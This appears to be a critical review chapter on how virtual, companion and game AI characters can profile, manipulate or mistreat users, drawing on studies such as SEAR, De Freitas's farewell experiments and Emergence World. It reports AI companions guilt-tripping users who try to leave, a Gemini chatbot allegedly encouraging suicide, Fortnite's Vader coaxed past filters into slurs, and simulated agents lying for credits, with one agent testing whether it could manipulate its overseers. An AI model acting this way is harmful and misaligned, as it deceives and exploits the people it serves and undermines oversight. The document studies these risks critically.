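Software can learn more about people by giving them a reason to move in a particular way. In *Exploring the Privacy Risks of Adversarial VR Game Design*, Nair, Garrido and colleagues (2022) built a virtual escape room, where players solve puzzles to get from one room to the next. Fifty people played it, and within a few minutes the program had inferred more than 25 facts about them, including their height, age and gender.

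One puzzle was easy for most people but impossible for anyone with a common form of red-green colour blindness. A player who got stuck on it probably revealed that she was colour-blind without being asked. Other rooms measured how quickly players reacted, which is related to age, or how far down they could squat, which gives some indication of fitness.

Some of these inferences are more reliable than others. A headset measures height almost directly, but a slow reaction can come from tiredness as well as age, and someone may fail a colour puzzle because she is distracted rather than colour-blind. Fifty players is also a small sample for testing how well a program can guess age or gender in the wider population.

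The players knew they were in a game but did not know its purpose. Nair and colleagues compare this to the quizzes through which the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica obtained most of its data on up to 87 million Facebook users. People concentrate on doing well in a game or quiz and forget to ask why someone wants their answers.

The experiment had no embodied agent, but an agent could create similar situations through social interaction. If the man in the bar tossed the newcomer a coin, her catch would show which hand she prefers and roughly how fast she reacts. Even an ordinary user can present people with something and watch how they respond, as Nair and colleagues point out, but an agent could do it with everyone who came in.

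Munilla Garrido, Nair and Song (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed 74 publications and found that many of the privacy tools people use on the web had no counterpart in virtual reality. *Going Incognito in the Metaverse* proposes one, based on differential privacy. The software adds random errors to measurements such as height before anyone else receives them. A number called ε (epsilon) limits how much a report can reveal, by making any reported height at most e^ε times as likely for one true height as for another. When ε is 1, that limit is about 2.7 times, so a single report reveals little about the user's true height. A smaller ε protects her better but distorts her movements more, which can make a game harder to play. The errors also do not hide what she says, and a false height would not hide her trouble with a colour puzzle.

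### A language model that coaches a person

*Shaping The Future* (2024), a proposal for a workshop on virtual-world policy, warns that headsets can capture data about bystanders. Researchers in China have built systems that use this ability for social engineering, or tricking people into giving away information or access.

*On the Feasibility of Using MultiModal LLMs to Execute AR Social Engineering* (Bi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called SEAR, in which one person wears augmented-reality glasses while talking face to face with a target. The glasses record the target's face, voice and surroundings. A language model combines these recordings with the target's public social media pages to build a profile, then suggests what the wearer might say to gain the target's trust.

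Because a person speaks the words, with a human face and voice, the study tests profiling and adaptation but not whether an artificial body would be equally convincing.

Sixty people took part in 180 conversations in simulated settings such as a coffee shop. They took turns as wearer and target, and they tried conversations with no technology, with glasses and a language model, and with the full system. After the full system, the researchers asked what people would do if the other person contacted them:

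| Action | Would definitely or probably do it |
|---|---|
| Open a link to a photo | 93.3% |
| Add the person on a social app | 93.3% |
| Open a text message | 91.7% |
| Answer a phone call | 85.0% |

These numbers do not show that SEAR would succeed in a real fraud, because nobody received a link or a call. *SEAR* (Yu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the data, nevertheless describes the first result as "phishing link clicks". Bi and colleagues also report no such figures for the plain conversations, and most people would probably answer a call from someone they had just had a pleasant chat with, especially if they had met through a university study.

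The evidence on trust is weaker still. Before the conversation, 26.7% of people gave the other person the top score of 5, and afterwards 76.7% gave a 4 or a 5, so the two shares aren't directly comparable. Since 35% of people started out sceptical or distrustful, between 26.7% and 65% could already have given a 4 or a 5. The share giving those scores therefore rose by between about 12 and 50 percentage points. In the published questionnaire, the trust question also has the same wording before and after the conversation, which may just be a misprint.

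Participants also knew far more than a real victim would. They had agreed to let the researchers collect their personal pages, and they played the attacker in some conversations. In the survey, they rated their experience "with SEAR". Because they swapped roles, some of those ratings may describe how it felt to wear the glasses rather than to be the target.

### Adapting the advice to the target

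SEAR took 43.3 seconds on average to produce a profile, a long delay when the wearer is face to face with a stranger. *PhySE* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut this to 10.5 seconds by training a model on social information in advance. After each reply, the system also estimates how much the target trusts the wearer. This estimate determines whether the wearer should stay friendly, try to seem more credible or ask for something. The process is the feedback loop Rosenberg describes, except that a person speaks to the target instead of a virtual agent.

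The study again had 60 participants, this time with 360 conversations. These were the average ratings of the experience, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Setting | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Plain conversation | 3.03 |
| Glasses and a language model | 4.13 |
| SEAR | 4.73 |
| PhySE | 4.83 |
| PhySE without the specially trained model | 2.93 |
| PhySE without the part that chooses a strategy | 3.00 |

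PhySE's advantage over SEAR is tiny. Of the 60 people, 50 gave PhySE the top rating and 46 gave it to SEAR, so four people account for most of the difference.

In the last two rows, the researchers removed one of PhySE's improvements at a time, and each time the rating fell to about the level of plain conversation, well below the simpler and older systems. If both improvements matter that much, it is unclear why SEAR did so well without them.

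PhySE is also doubtful as an independent result. The two studies report the same numbers of men and women, the same age range and average age, and the same distribution of ratings for SEAR, so the researchers may have reused earlier participants or data. An unconnected group would need to repeat the experiment, preferably measuring what people do when they receive a message a week later.

In a virtual world, such a system could speak to the target directly, without a person who has to read its suggestions and repeat them naturally. But both systems start from the target's real face, which an avatar hides. The man in the bar would first have to find out who the newcomer is, by asking her or by recognising her movements. PhySE also needed about six seconds to produce each suggestion, and a pause that long before every reply would seem strange.

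### A defence and its limits

*UNSEEN* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, proposes a defence that combines three controls. The glasses check each face against a stored list before passing anything on. The language model undergoes "unlearning", further training that disrupts what it knows about protected people. A final filter blocks suggested remarks that would expose a protected person.

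In a test of the defence, people's average willingness to open links, add the person, read messages and answer calls fell by at least 61%. Between 85% and 93.3% of people said they were likely to do each of these things with SEAR alone, and nobody said so with the defence in place.

That result may overstate how well the defence works. People rated the protected conversations 1.12 out of 5, compared with 3.03 for plain conversation in the PhySE study. If the defence only removed the attacker's advantage, the rating should have returned to about the level of plain conversation. The defence seems to have made the conversations unpleasant, which may be why people refused later contact. A real attacker whose glasses had this effect would take them off and rely on his own social skills.

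The defence also relies on the companies that make the glasses, the model and the software agent to build in controls. An attacker can choose products without these controls, or modify his own. Protecting someone requires a stored record of her face and personal details, which would be valuable to a thief. The people who tested the defence had also designed the attack. They report the same figures for SEAR as those from 2025, although they describe a study with twice as many conversations.

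The control on the glasses would be useless in a virtual world because no camera points at the user's face. The other two could still help if the company that provides the agent's language model applied them, but an operator who runs his own model could leave them out.

### Who would want the information

SEAR and PhySE simulate attempts at fraud. A scammer needs enough personal detail to seem like a friend, and enough trust that the victim will open what the scammer sends.

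Companies might want profiles of users for advertising. Tailoring messages to a profile seems to add little persuasive power, so the profile may be more useful for deciding whom to approach and how much to charge. A lender or an insurer could also use information about a user's income and health in ways the user would never have agreed to.

Surveillance requires less conversation. A government trying to identify the dissident behind an anonymous avatar, or a man looking for a former partner who has changed her account, mainly needs to recognise one person among many. Movement data could help them do this even if the person never speaks to an agent.

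None of these studies documents a real case of an embodied agent drawing personal information out of a user. The closest real examples are Cambridge Analytica's quizzes, which asked questions without using a character, and the bots in Second Life, which had bodies but collected data about residents by watching them.

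## Companion characters that profit from attachment

A companion character is an agent that a company offers as a friend or romantic partner. Many users come to talk about themselves, so the company doesn't need to trick them into it. The company makes money when users keep coming back, so it has a reason to make leaving difficult. The best study of how companion apps do this covered text conversations, but some companions also have virtual bodies.

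### Ani's affection meter

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, added a companion called Ani to its Grok chatbot in July 2025. Ani is an animated young woman in the style of a Japanese cartoon, who moves on the user's phone screen and speaks aloud. Unlike the man in the bar, she doesn't appear in a shared virtual world, and her users know that she is software.

The app gives the relationship a score. KOCPC, a technology blog whose writer tried Ani, reported that an affection level occasionally appears at the side of the screen. It rises when the user chats, pays compliments or spends time with the character. CyberLink's *Complete Guide to Ani*, a weak source because it comes from a software vendor, gives the range as −10 to +15, divided into five levels. According to The New York Times' *Elon Musk gambles on sexualised AI companions*, higher levels unlock more sexual content, including the ability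 to strip Ani down to lingerie. TechDevNotes' *Grok Companion Ani* lists six outfits in all.

In Rosenberg's feedback loop the software adjusts, but Ani's user also watches a score and adjusts what he says. One early user complained on X that only flirting raised his score, not ordinary conversation, and asked what xAI was trying to make people do. He may have been wrong about how the app calculates the score, but users can learn from a meter like this which behaviour the operator wants without being asked for it.

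Ani's body matters here mainly because xAI can use it to reward users. A higher score lets them see Ani in new outfits or with fewer clothes on and, according to CyberLink, unlocks new animations. A text-only companion could unlock more explicit messages, but it couldn't offer these visual rewards.

Common Sense Media, an American organisation that rates technology for families, tested Grok's companions between November 2025 and January 2026, using accounts for users aged 13 to 17. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) found that users had to pay for full access to the companions and could unlock clothing by keeping up a "streak" of regular use. The app sent notifications inviting users to resume conversations, including sexual ones. Companions behaved possessively, compared themselves with the user's real friends and claimed to be "real". When a tester suggested talking all night, the companion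 agreed at once.

Users didn't have to give their age on the website, and the app accepted any age they entered. Teenagers who gave their true age could use only one companion, a red panda called Good Rudi. After long conversations, even Good Rudi began to answer in the adult companions' voices and with sexual content. Common Sense Media gives examples rather than rates, so its tests show what the companions can do but not how often they do it.

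### What xAI wanted from Ani

404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported that Grok's website had exposed the prompts for several characters, including Ani. A prompt is a written instruction that tells a language model how to behave, so xAI deliberately wrote at least part of Ani's personality.

vc.ru's *Возможность создания сексуализированного контента в Grok была частью стратегии*, a Russian summary of a Washington Post report, goes further. It describes Musk pressing at meetings for a measure of how long users spend talking to Grok, and says that xAI tuned Ani to use emotional and sexual stimuli to keep them there. This account is second-hand and relies partly on unnamed sources. If it is accurate, the affection meter had the same purpose as the time measure.

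It is hard to tell whether Ani brought in many users. *Grok Is Gaining on ChatGPT and Gemini* (Kantrowitz, 2026) reports that Grok's share of daily American chatbot-app users rose from 1.6% to 15.2% in the year to January 2026. It presents the companion as one of the features meant to attract men, who made up 82% of Grok's weekly users. But men also made up 77.8% of the users of Claude, which has no such companion. An analyst quoted in Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) thought the biggest reason for the growth was promotion on X, Musk's social network. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026, so Ani now belongs to a much larger business.

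### Replika and its 2023 update

Replika is an older companion app. Users can talk to their companion by text, and the app has also offered companions with three-dimensional bodies, both on screen and in virtual reality. Harvard Gazette's *I exist solely for you, remember?* (2025) describes earlier research in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion.

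In 2023 Replika's developer changed the companion's language model and added safeguards against erotic role play. Many users were reportedly devastated, and one compared the change to a partner being "lobotomized", as Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) recount in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*. They note that every such relationship includes a third party, the developer, whose goals may differ from the user's. The developer could cause this distress without intending harm, because some users experienced a change to the product as a change to a person they loved.

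Gabriel and colleagues also argue that realistic avatars and human-sounding voices draw users more strongly to a chatbot. This is plausible, but the Replika findings can't confirm it because they don't separate people who interacted with the avatar from people who only typed.

### What companion apps reply to a goodbye

People often say goodbye to a companion before closing the app. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues studied how companions reply on PolyBuzz, Talkie, Replika, Character.ai, Chai and Flourish. They held 200 conversations on each app, using new accounts or fresh chats. After four exchanges, they sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two people independently classified the replies and agreed almost every time.

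| Tactic | Example or description | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% |
| Fear of missing out | "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 15.5% |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going." | 13.4% |
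| Ignoring the goodbye | The reply carries on the conversation | 3.2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.

PolyBuzz replied manipulatively to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a mental wellbeing app, never did. The study's headline average of 37% excludes Flourish, and including it would lower the average to 31%.

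De Freitas and colleagues sent these "real farewells" themselves, after four exchanges on a new account. That is not much like a friendship, and the apps might behave better or worse towards someone who has used them for a year. The method does show that this behaviour doesn't depend on a long relationship, since on the worst apps it was the normal reply to someone who had just started using them.

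Flourish shows that a company can build a companion that doesn't use these lines. De Freitas and colleagues don't know whether the lines in other companies' companions came from the companies' instructions, from training that rewarded longer conversations, or from something the models picked up without anyone intending it.

### How long people stayed

The next experiment tested whether such replies work. On 24 May 2025, De Freitas and colleagues paid 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a text companion they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each person then picked a farewell from a short list and received one of six replies. One reply was a polite goodbye. The other five each used a tactic from the table, but none ignored the farewell. People could then leave or go on chatting for up to ten minutes.

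| Jessie's reply | Average further time (seconds) | Average further messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite goodbye | 15.9 | 0.23 |
| Emotional neglect | 41.7 | 0.93 |
| Premature exit | 43.1 | 0.98 |
| Pressure to respond | 55.1 | 1.46 |
| Restraint | 63.3 | 1.59 |
| Fear of missing out | 97.8 | 3.60 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the polite goodbye did. The often-repeated claim that manipulation increases engagement "up to 14 times" refers to messages in the last row, and the ratio is so large because hardly anyone replied to the polite goodbye. The largest gain in time was about 82 seconds, which is very little for one person on one evening, though a company with millions of users might value it.

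The comparison also somewhat favours the tactics, because "Goodbye and take care" closes a conversation while each manipulative reply leaves something open. A harmless question, such as whether the user had enjoyed the chat, would probably have drawn replies too. The experiment had no such condition, so part of the effect may come from people answering when spoken to.

After the conversation ended, the researchers asked people how curious, angry, guilty and entertained they had felt when the reply arrived. Curiosity helped to explain why they stayed for Jessie's "one more thing". Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words but not the extra time, a pattern that fits people who complain and then leave. Guilt and enjoyment did not help to explain any of these effects. Because the ratings were collected afterwards, some people may have concluded that they had been curious only because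 they had stayed.

In a sample of 250 conversations in which users wrote back, three-quarters restated that they were leaving. About 43% were polite, even when Jessie's reply had been hostile. One user told Jessie to take care of itself. Another, whom Jessie had supposedly grabbed by the arm, offered to talk again after eight that evening.

In these chats, the grab was only described in text. An embodied agent could stand in the doorway of the virtual bar or look hurt as the newcomer turns to leave. Nobody has repeated the experiment with embodied agents, so we don't know whether these tactics would keep people longer or make them angry sooner.

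### Which tactics a company would choose

In another experiment, 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and imagined it had happened in a companion app. Those who read the restraint reply rated their intention to stop using the app at 73.8 out of 100, compared with 45.6 for a neutral goodbye. The neediest reply scored 70.0. The reply that appealed to fear of missing out scored 43.0, no worse than the neutral goodbye. It also made people no more inclined to warn others than the neutral goodbye did.

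A company that tested all five would therefore have good reason to drop the grabbing and pleading and keep the teaser. De Freitas says in Karpas (2026), *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this tactic. His own data are a little more encouraging, since people on average rated the teaser as more manipulative than the neutral goodbye, though they didn't seem to hold it against the company. De Freitas (2026) adds, in the abstract for an April talk also called *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, that curiosity is less likely to keep people chatting if they perceive manipulative intent. Recognising the trick may therefore help, which was also the idea behind the training that Fan and colleagues tested.

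The teaser needs almost no relationship to work. It was as effective after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. Neither is long enough for a user to become attached, so these experiments test the effects of curiosity and politeness. The evidence on how an operator could exploit attachment is less direct.

### From attachment to leverage

Attachment usually begins with disclosure. In the Future of Life Institute interview *How AI Companions Trap Users Through Addictive Design*, law scholar Claire Boine discusses how apps that are free at first can foster dependency and expose intimate data. By the time a user has to pay, she may have told her companion about her divorce and her mother's illness. If she switched to a rival product, she would have to start again with a companion that has none of this history.

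HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions* summarises a May 2026 working paper in which De Freitas applies attachment theory, the psychology of bonds such as those between children and parents, to AI companions. De Freitas argues that users show all four signs of attachment: they stay close to the companion, are distressed at separation, turn to it for comfort and draw confidence from it. In one study of 14 Replika users, people had fitted the app into routines such as lunch or going to bed. In another, users rated their companion as closer than anyone in their lives except a family member.

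A companion can make users feel guilty by seeming to need something in return. Karpas gives the example of the Tamagotchi, a 1996 toy with a digital creature that died if its owner neglected it. Owners looked after it even though they knew it wasn't alive. De Freitas similarly says that companions present themselves as needing care as well as giving it. Guilt had no detectable effect in his farewell experiment, but the participants had known the companion, Jessie, for only 15 minutes. Users who have said goodnight to the same character for a year might find "I need you" much harder to ignore, but only a long study of real users could show whether they do.

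Operators can make money from a user's attachment to a companion. Someone who cancels a film subscription can watch the films elsewhere, but someone who cancels a companion loses a character that remembers her, and the company alone decides whether she can have it back. The company can raise the price, charge extra for affection, or have the companion ask for a gift. xAI already charges for full access to its characters. The grief over Replika's update suggests that some users would pay a great deal to prevent such a loss, though we can't infer from it how much.

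Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, says in Karpas's programme that almost all users know they are talking to software. She therefore thinks that lawmakers who rely on regular reminders of this misunderstand how people use these products.

### One-sided bonds

Matthias Scheutz, a researcher in human–robot interaction, saw a more general danger in relationships like these. He starts *The Inherent Dangers of Unidirectional Emotional Bonds between Humans and Social Robots* from the idea that human emotions evolved among creatures that shared them. If a man's friend trusts him, he usually cares about her and would feel guilty about cheating her. These feelings protect her even though she can't see them. A robot can arouse the same trust without having anything to stop it from cheating the person who trusts it.

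In Scheutz's example, a hacker takes over a household robot and uses its owner's affection to sell her things. A human friend asked to do this might refuse, or at least feel bad, but the robot most likely cannot do either. Although Scheutz was writing about physical robots, his argument applies to any agent that people become fond of. The operator of a commercial companion could do the same without a hacker, because the operator already controls what the character says.

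Human relationships are less safe than the argument suggests. Swindlers exploit lonely people every day, and guilt evidently doesn't stop them. The people behind a companion could also feel guilty, but their distance from users probably weakens that guilt a good deal. A swindler has to listen to the person he is cheating, while a product manager who changes how a companion says goodbye may see only a graph of session lengths.

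Scheutz suggested that designers should be required to give complex robots their own emotional mechanisms, as a basis for feelings about themselves and others. This would help only if those feelings restrained the machine. An operator could more easily build a character that displays feelings without having any, and users would see no difference. Characters in companion apps already tell users how much they will be missed.

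### Loneliness and the people who value companions

Many users would object to this description because they chose their companions, enjoy them and don't feel exploited. When OpenAI retired the chatbot model GPT-4o in February 2026, Kantrowitz reported a wave of grief among users who had grown fond of it. Their grief is evidence of dependence but not necessarily of harm, since people also grieve for things that were good for them.

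Experimental research supports their view. IBTimes UK's *AI Girlfriends Are Entering Minecraft and Discord* (2026) reports that research published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* in June 2025 found that AI companions reduced loneliness while people were using them. De Freitas also led that research, and it prompted him to look for harms as well. The relief didn't last without further conversation. Short-lived relief still has value, since a phone call to a friend may also help for only an evening. But because the relief fades, a companion can be good for a lonely user and still bring her back every day, which benefits a company that charges by the month.

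A study published in *Psychological Science* in April 2026 followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. According to IBTimes UK, people whose use of social chatbots increased tended to feel more emotionally isolated later. The researchers measured isolation with a single question. Chatbot use didn't significantly predict a decline in wider social connection, and people who felt less connected were also more likely to turn to chatbots.

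The researchers cautioned that this exploratory result doesn't prove that chatbots cause loneliness. A divorce, for example, might cause a woman both to talk to a chatbot more in March and to feel more isolated in September. Isolated people might also seek out chatbots and then see less of their friends as a result.

The two findings are compatible. A companion could ease a user's loneliness in the short term and worsen it over a year. Companions could also be harmless but popular among people whose lives are getting worse. A long experiment that assigned some people a companion and others none would help show which explanation is right. Ideally, some of the companions would have bodies and others would not, because neither study, as IBTimes UK describes it, compares the two kinds.

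### The Gavalas lawsuit

The father of Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man who died by suicide in 2025, sued Google over his son's conversations with Gemini, a chatbot without a visible body. According to Business Standard, the father alleges that Gavalas had come to regard the chatbot as a female partner. He also alleges that it told Gavalas he had to leave his physical body to be united with "her", and reassured him when he said he was afraid to die.

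Google has replied that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm. It also said that Gemini told Gavalas it was an AI and referred him to a crisis line many times, and that AI models are not perfect. The allegations are one side's account, and we can't tell from a few quoted lines what else the conversations contained or what caused his death.

If the allegations are true, a chatbot with no face or body can gain enormous influence over someone, and this kind of harm doesn't have to serve the operator. Companies profit from keeping users attached, but Google had nothing to gain from this man's death.

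### Assistants with cute faces

In 2026 large companies also began to give friendly faces to software that runs errands. Meta's Muse, an assistant that sends email, shops and books travel for its user, appears as Jolly, a character a bit like a teddy bear that blinks and waves. Meta also sells Muse Charm, a pocket device with a small screen for Jolly. OpenAI's Dots are assistants with brightly coloured, rounded faces that float across the screen and talk.

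A cute character can be commercially useful even if users don't fall in love with it. De and Maddox argue in *AI agents with friendly faces and adorable bodies can distract you* that cuteness makes people less sceptical, so they grant an assistant more access and are less likely to read the terms. They also expect attachment to make an assistant harder to give up. Pickle, a start-up whose assistant looks like a purple animal with large eyes, similarly promises in its advertising that people will share more with "something alive you grow attached to".

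De and Maddox cite research in which people confided more in a friendly character than in a plain tool, but they report no experiment on Jolly or Dots, and Pickle's promise is advertising. The meta-analysis of the "persona effect" is another reason for doubt. A fair test would give two groups the same assistant, one with a face and one without, and count how many accounts each group let it use. The test should last at least a month, because the character's charm may wear off.

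The risk from an assistant depends heavily on what it can access. De and Maddox report that Muse has read one user's text messages and given out another person's home address, without the users' knowledge. An assistant represented by a plain grey icon could have done both with the same access. If cuteness contributes, it does so when the user decides how much access to give. The man in the bar has to persuade the newcomer to spend her money, but an assistant that shops for her could favour a sponsor's products without persuading her. De and Maddox report no case of Muse or Dots doing this.

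## Language-model characters that misbehave without being told to

The companies behind companion apps may never have intended them to plead with users to stay. If so, an operator could unintentionally end up with a character that mistreats users. By contrast, researchers scripted the hostile characters described earlier, and whoever deploys the man in the bar wants the newcomer's money. It is less clear how a character will behave when its operator doesn't want it to mistreat users, or has tried to prevent it.

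### Darth Vader joins Fortnite

Fortnite is an online game by Epic Games in which players fight until one person or squad is left. On 16 May 2025 Epic added a talking version of Darth Vader, the villain of the *Star Wars* films. Players who defeated him could recruit him, according to Insider Gaming's *Epic is Rushing To Patch AI Darth Vader Slurs in Fortnite*. He then fought beside them and answered them over voice chat.

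Google's language model Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote Vader's replies. Players heard them in an artificial copy of the voice of James Earl Jones, who voiced Vader in the films and died in 2024. Disney said that Jones's family had been closely consulted.

Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* reports that Epic said it had built instructions and filters to stop replies that broke its community rules or could harm players. Someone who looked through the game's code found bans on sexual and romantic language, politics and negative body image, among other subjects. Children could talk to Vader only after a parent had switched the feature on.

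He swore on his first day. The streamer Loserfruit got him to repeat an expletive while he scolded her for using it. Epic said that it changed him within 30 minutes, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*. About 40 minutes after the swearing, another player got him to say an anti-gay slur, as PC Gamer's *Fortnite added an AI-powered Darth Vader* recounts. Epic replied that Vader had been responding to a prompt about "carcinogens", and changed him again. (The slur is also old British slang for a cigarette, which probably explains how the player got there.)

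If those times are right, the first fix was already in place when the slur came. A language model has no script from which Epic could delete offensive lines, so the company had to respond to each new trick as players found it.

### What players provoked and what Vader started

These are the best-known examples of his conduct, with what is known about how each one began:

| What Vader did | What came before it |
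|---|---|
| Repeated an expletive | A player swore at him |
| Said an anti-gay slur | A player steered him towards words for carcinogens |
| Belittled the Spanish language | A player asked whether he spoke Spanish, by the player's own account |
| Suggested that a player was disappointed with a Jeep | Unknown |
| Killed members of his own squad (alleged) | They called him "daddy" |

The swearing and the slur are poor evidence that a character abused its users, because players wanted to hear those words and laughed when they did. If anything, this resembles people abusing agents, which researchers were already discussing in 2005. A squad member who had no part in the joke could still have been hurt by the slur.

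The answer about Spanish is more relevant. Epic had limited Vader to English, so he only needed to say no. Instead he called Spanish "a useful tongue for smugglers and spice-traders" and said that its strategic value was minimal. A player who grew up speaking Spanish would have asked a civil question and received a mild insult. Many people would enjoy that from a famous villain, but the insult contains no word that a filter would catch, and contempt is part of the character Epic had asked the model to play.

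Vader seems to have brought up the Jeep himself. He told the player that he sensed uncertainty about the vehicle, and when the player agreed, he said he saw little purpose in it. Insider Gaming's *Fortnite Has Added Darth Vader AI to the Game* cites a leak that he could speak without a cue. The Jeep was officially licensed, so Vader was criticizing a commercial partner's product, which Epic can't have wanted.

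The alleged killings of players are the only reported behavior in which the character used his body against users, and the evidence for them is weak. Dark Horizons, an entertainment site, repeated them, along with alleged threats, from someone else's list, which it also called alleged. Even if the killings happened, a player killed in Fortnite loses one match.

People shared these clips because they were funny or shocking, so they show what Vader could say but not how often he said it. Epic also made him leave the squad if a player kept trying to make him break his instructions, and that player couldn't recruit him again in the same session. This may have discouraged the pranks, but it didn't help players who had asked civil questions.

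### Epic's rules for characters that other people build

Fortnite players can also visit "islands", games that other users have made. In April 2026 Epic released a test version of a tool for adding talking AI characters to them. According to Epic Games' *Bring NPCs to Life with AI-Powered Conversations* (2026), an island's creator writes a description of how the character thinks and behaves, then picks a voice. A newer Gemini model processes what players say and writes the replies. The character's decisions can change the game. In Epic's example, players have to convince a character that they are worthy before the castle gates open.

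The same announcement introduced rule 1.22, which forbids creators to do three things:

- design a character to give medical or mental health guidance
- make a character that plays a date, a romantic partner or another intimate companion
- try to get round Epic's safety systems

Creators who break the rule can lose their accounts. AI characters are also subject to general rules in Epic Games' *Fortnite Developer Rules* (2026), including bans on scamming players, gathering their personal information and publishing threatening or demeaning content.

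A creator couldn't openly build the man in the bar under these rules. The tool would also suit that character badly, because he needs to remember a conversation from the evening before, and Epic describes characters that remember what has happened in the current game session.

Rule 1.22 mostly concerns what creators set out to make. If a harmless innkeeper unexpectedly starts to mock players, his creator hasn't designed him to do anything forbidden. Epic then depends on its filters and on complaints. According to Epic Games' *Can I report something an LLM-powered character says in Fortnite?*, players can report what a character said by choosing "Conversational AI" in the game's report menu. Reporting works well for slurs but less well for flattery or guilt-tripping, because players who don't notice the manipulation won't report it.

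### Five towns of language-model agents

The Fortnite clips show snatches of conversation, while *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes what language-model agents did when they lived together in a 15-day simulation. Emergence AI, where the researchers work, built five copies of a virtual town and put ten agents in each. Each of four towns used a different language model, and the fifth mixed all four. Every town had the same map, roles and rules.

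The agents appeared as figures in a three-dimensional town with more than 40 locations, but the language models controlled them by choosing from a menu of over 120 actions. The agents could talk, vote, write blog posts and hug each other. They could also punch or intimidate another agent, steal its credits, or set a building on fire. They needed credits to recharge their energy, and died if it ran out.

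Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, the company's summary of the experiment, gives these results:

| Model running the agents | Crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 |

The Grok town died out in about four days. The GPT-5-mini agents were peaceful but didn't do what they needed to survive, and all died within a week. Their low crime count is therefore weak evidence of restraint.

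There is little reason to rely on the exact numbers. Akkil and colleagues count 237 crimes in the mixed town, not 352, and they give two different totals, 28 and 56, for the fires set by its most active arsonist. The company ran each town several times and reports that the general pattern held, but it published detailed figures for only one run of each. It also used cheaper models, not their developers' best. Still, the difference between 683 crimes and none is too large for a counting error to plausibly explain.

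### How much the agents were told to do

The agents' instructions had suggested violence. Each agent had to keep up an "Influence" score, and the instructions listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to do so, along with kissing and hugging. However, the next sentence described physical violence as criminal.

Some roles went further. The "conflict mediator" was instructed to manufacture conflict, by physical confrontation among other means. The "intel specialist" was to take what it could and use information as leverage. Akkil and colleagues say they included the criminal actions to create moral dilemmas.

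But the ten Claude agents had the same hints and roles, and they hit nobody, so the choice of model seems to have mattered a great deal. If that also holds for characters who meet people, an operator could change how its characters treat users by switching to a cheaper model, without changing their instructions.

An agent's surroundings may also affect how often it misbehaves. The Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town, but in 0.4% in the mixed town. One Claude agent, Kade, behaved worse in the mixed town. After a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home, Kade threatened that agent once and stole from it twice. Emergence AI presents this as a sign that safe agents can learn unsafe norms from their peers. Retaliation is a simpler explanation, and those three acts were Kade's only offences in 4,122 actions.

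### Agents that begged for money they didn't need

The Claude town had no violence but the most confirmed lies. Its agents told others that they had no credits left and would shut down unless someone sent them one, but the town's records showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such messages there, compared with seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. The 18 messages came from a handful of episodes, because the same plea sent to five agents counted as five messages.

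The man in the bar does much the same when he mentions that he is short of money. The published instructions didn't suggest this trick to the agents. It is unclear whether any rule forbade it, because Akkil and colleagues list deception among the prohibited acts in one passage but treat it as breaking no explicit rule in another.

These lies would also be harder to prevent than the punches. Akkil and colleagues recommend building limits into the software so that an action fails unless certain conditions are met, whatever the agent has decided. An operator could use this approach to stop a character from hitting anyone, but couldn't use it to stop lying without also taking away speech, which a companion or shop assistant needs to do its job.

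The victims were all other agents, and the fact that agents shared credits when asked doesn't show whether people would. An agent called Mira came closest to targeting humans. According to Emergence AI, it began testing whether its billboard posts could manipulate the people running the simulation, though the company doesn't report that anyone was influenced. Mira's role was to run social experiments and spread "strategic information", so it was extending its instructions to a new audience.

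Emergence AI also has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells agent technology to businesses, and *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (Angelo, 2026) describes it as an enterprise AI start-up. The company's summary concludes that future agents will need "formally verified safety architectures", meaning controls that engineers have mathematically proved to work, and a company in this business could profit if customers agreed. The results could still be correct, and the company has released its instructions and logs so that others can check them. It also says that it isn't making causal claims about the models.

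### Three routes to unplanned harm

The first route is through reward, since an operator who judges characters by how long people talk to them, or how much people buy, may select for manipulation without noticing. Suppose an island's creator tries out two innkeepers. Players talk to the first four times on average. The second happens to sulk when players leave, and they talk to him six times on average. The creator keeps the second because of his higher average and never learns about the sulking.

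Epic Games now lets creators publish Fortnite islands with AI characters, and shows them what share of players talk to the characters and how many times on average. Creators can earn money from players' engagement and from sales on their islands, so they have an incentive to use characters that increase either one. The incentive doesn't show that any character has become manipulative as a result. The closest evidence is that companion apps use manipulative tactics when users say goodbye, but those tactics may have another cause.

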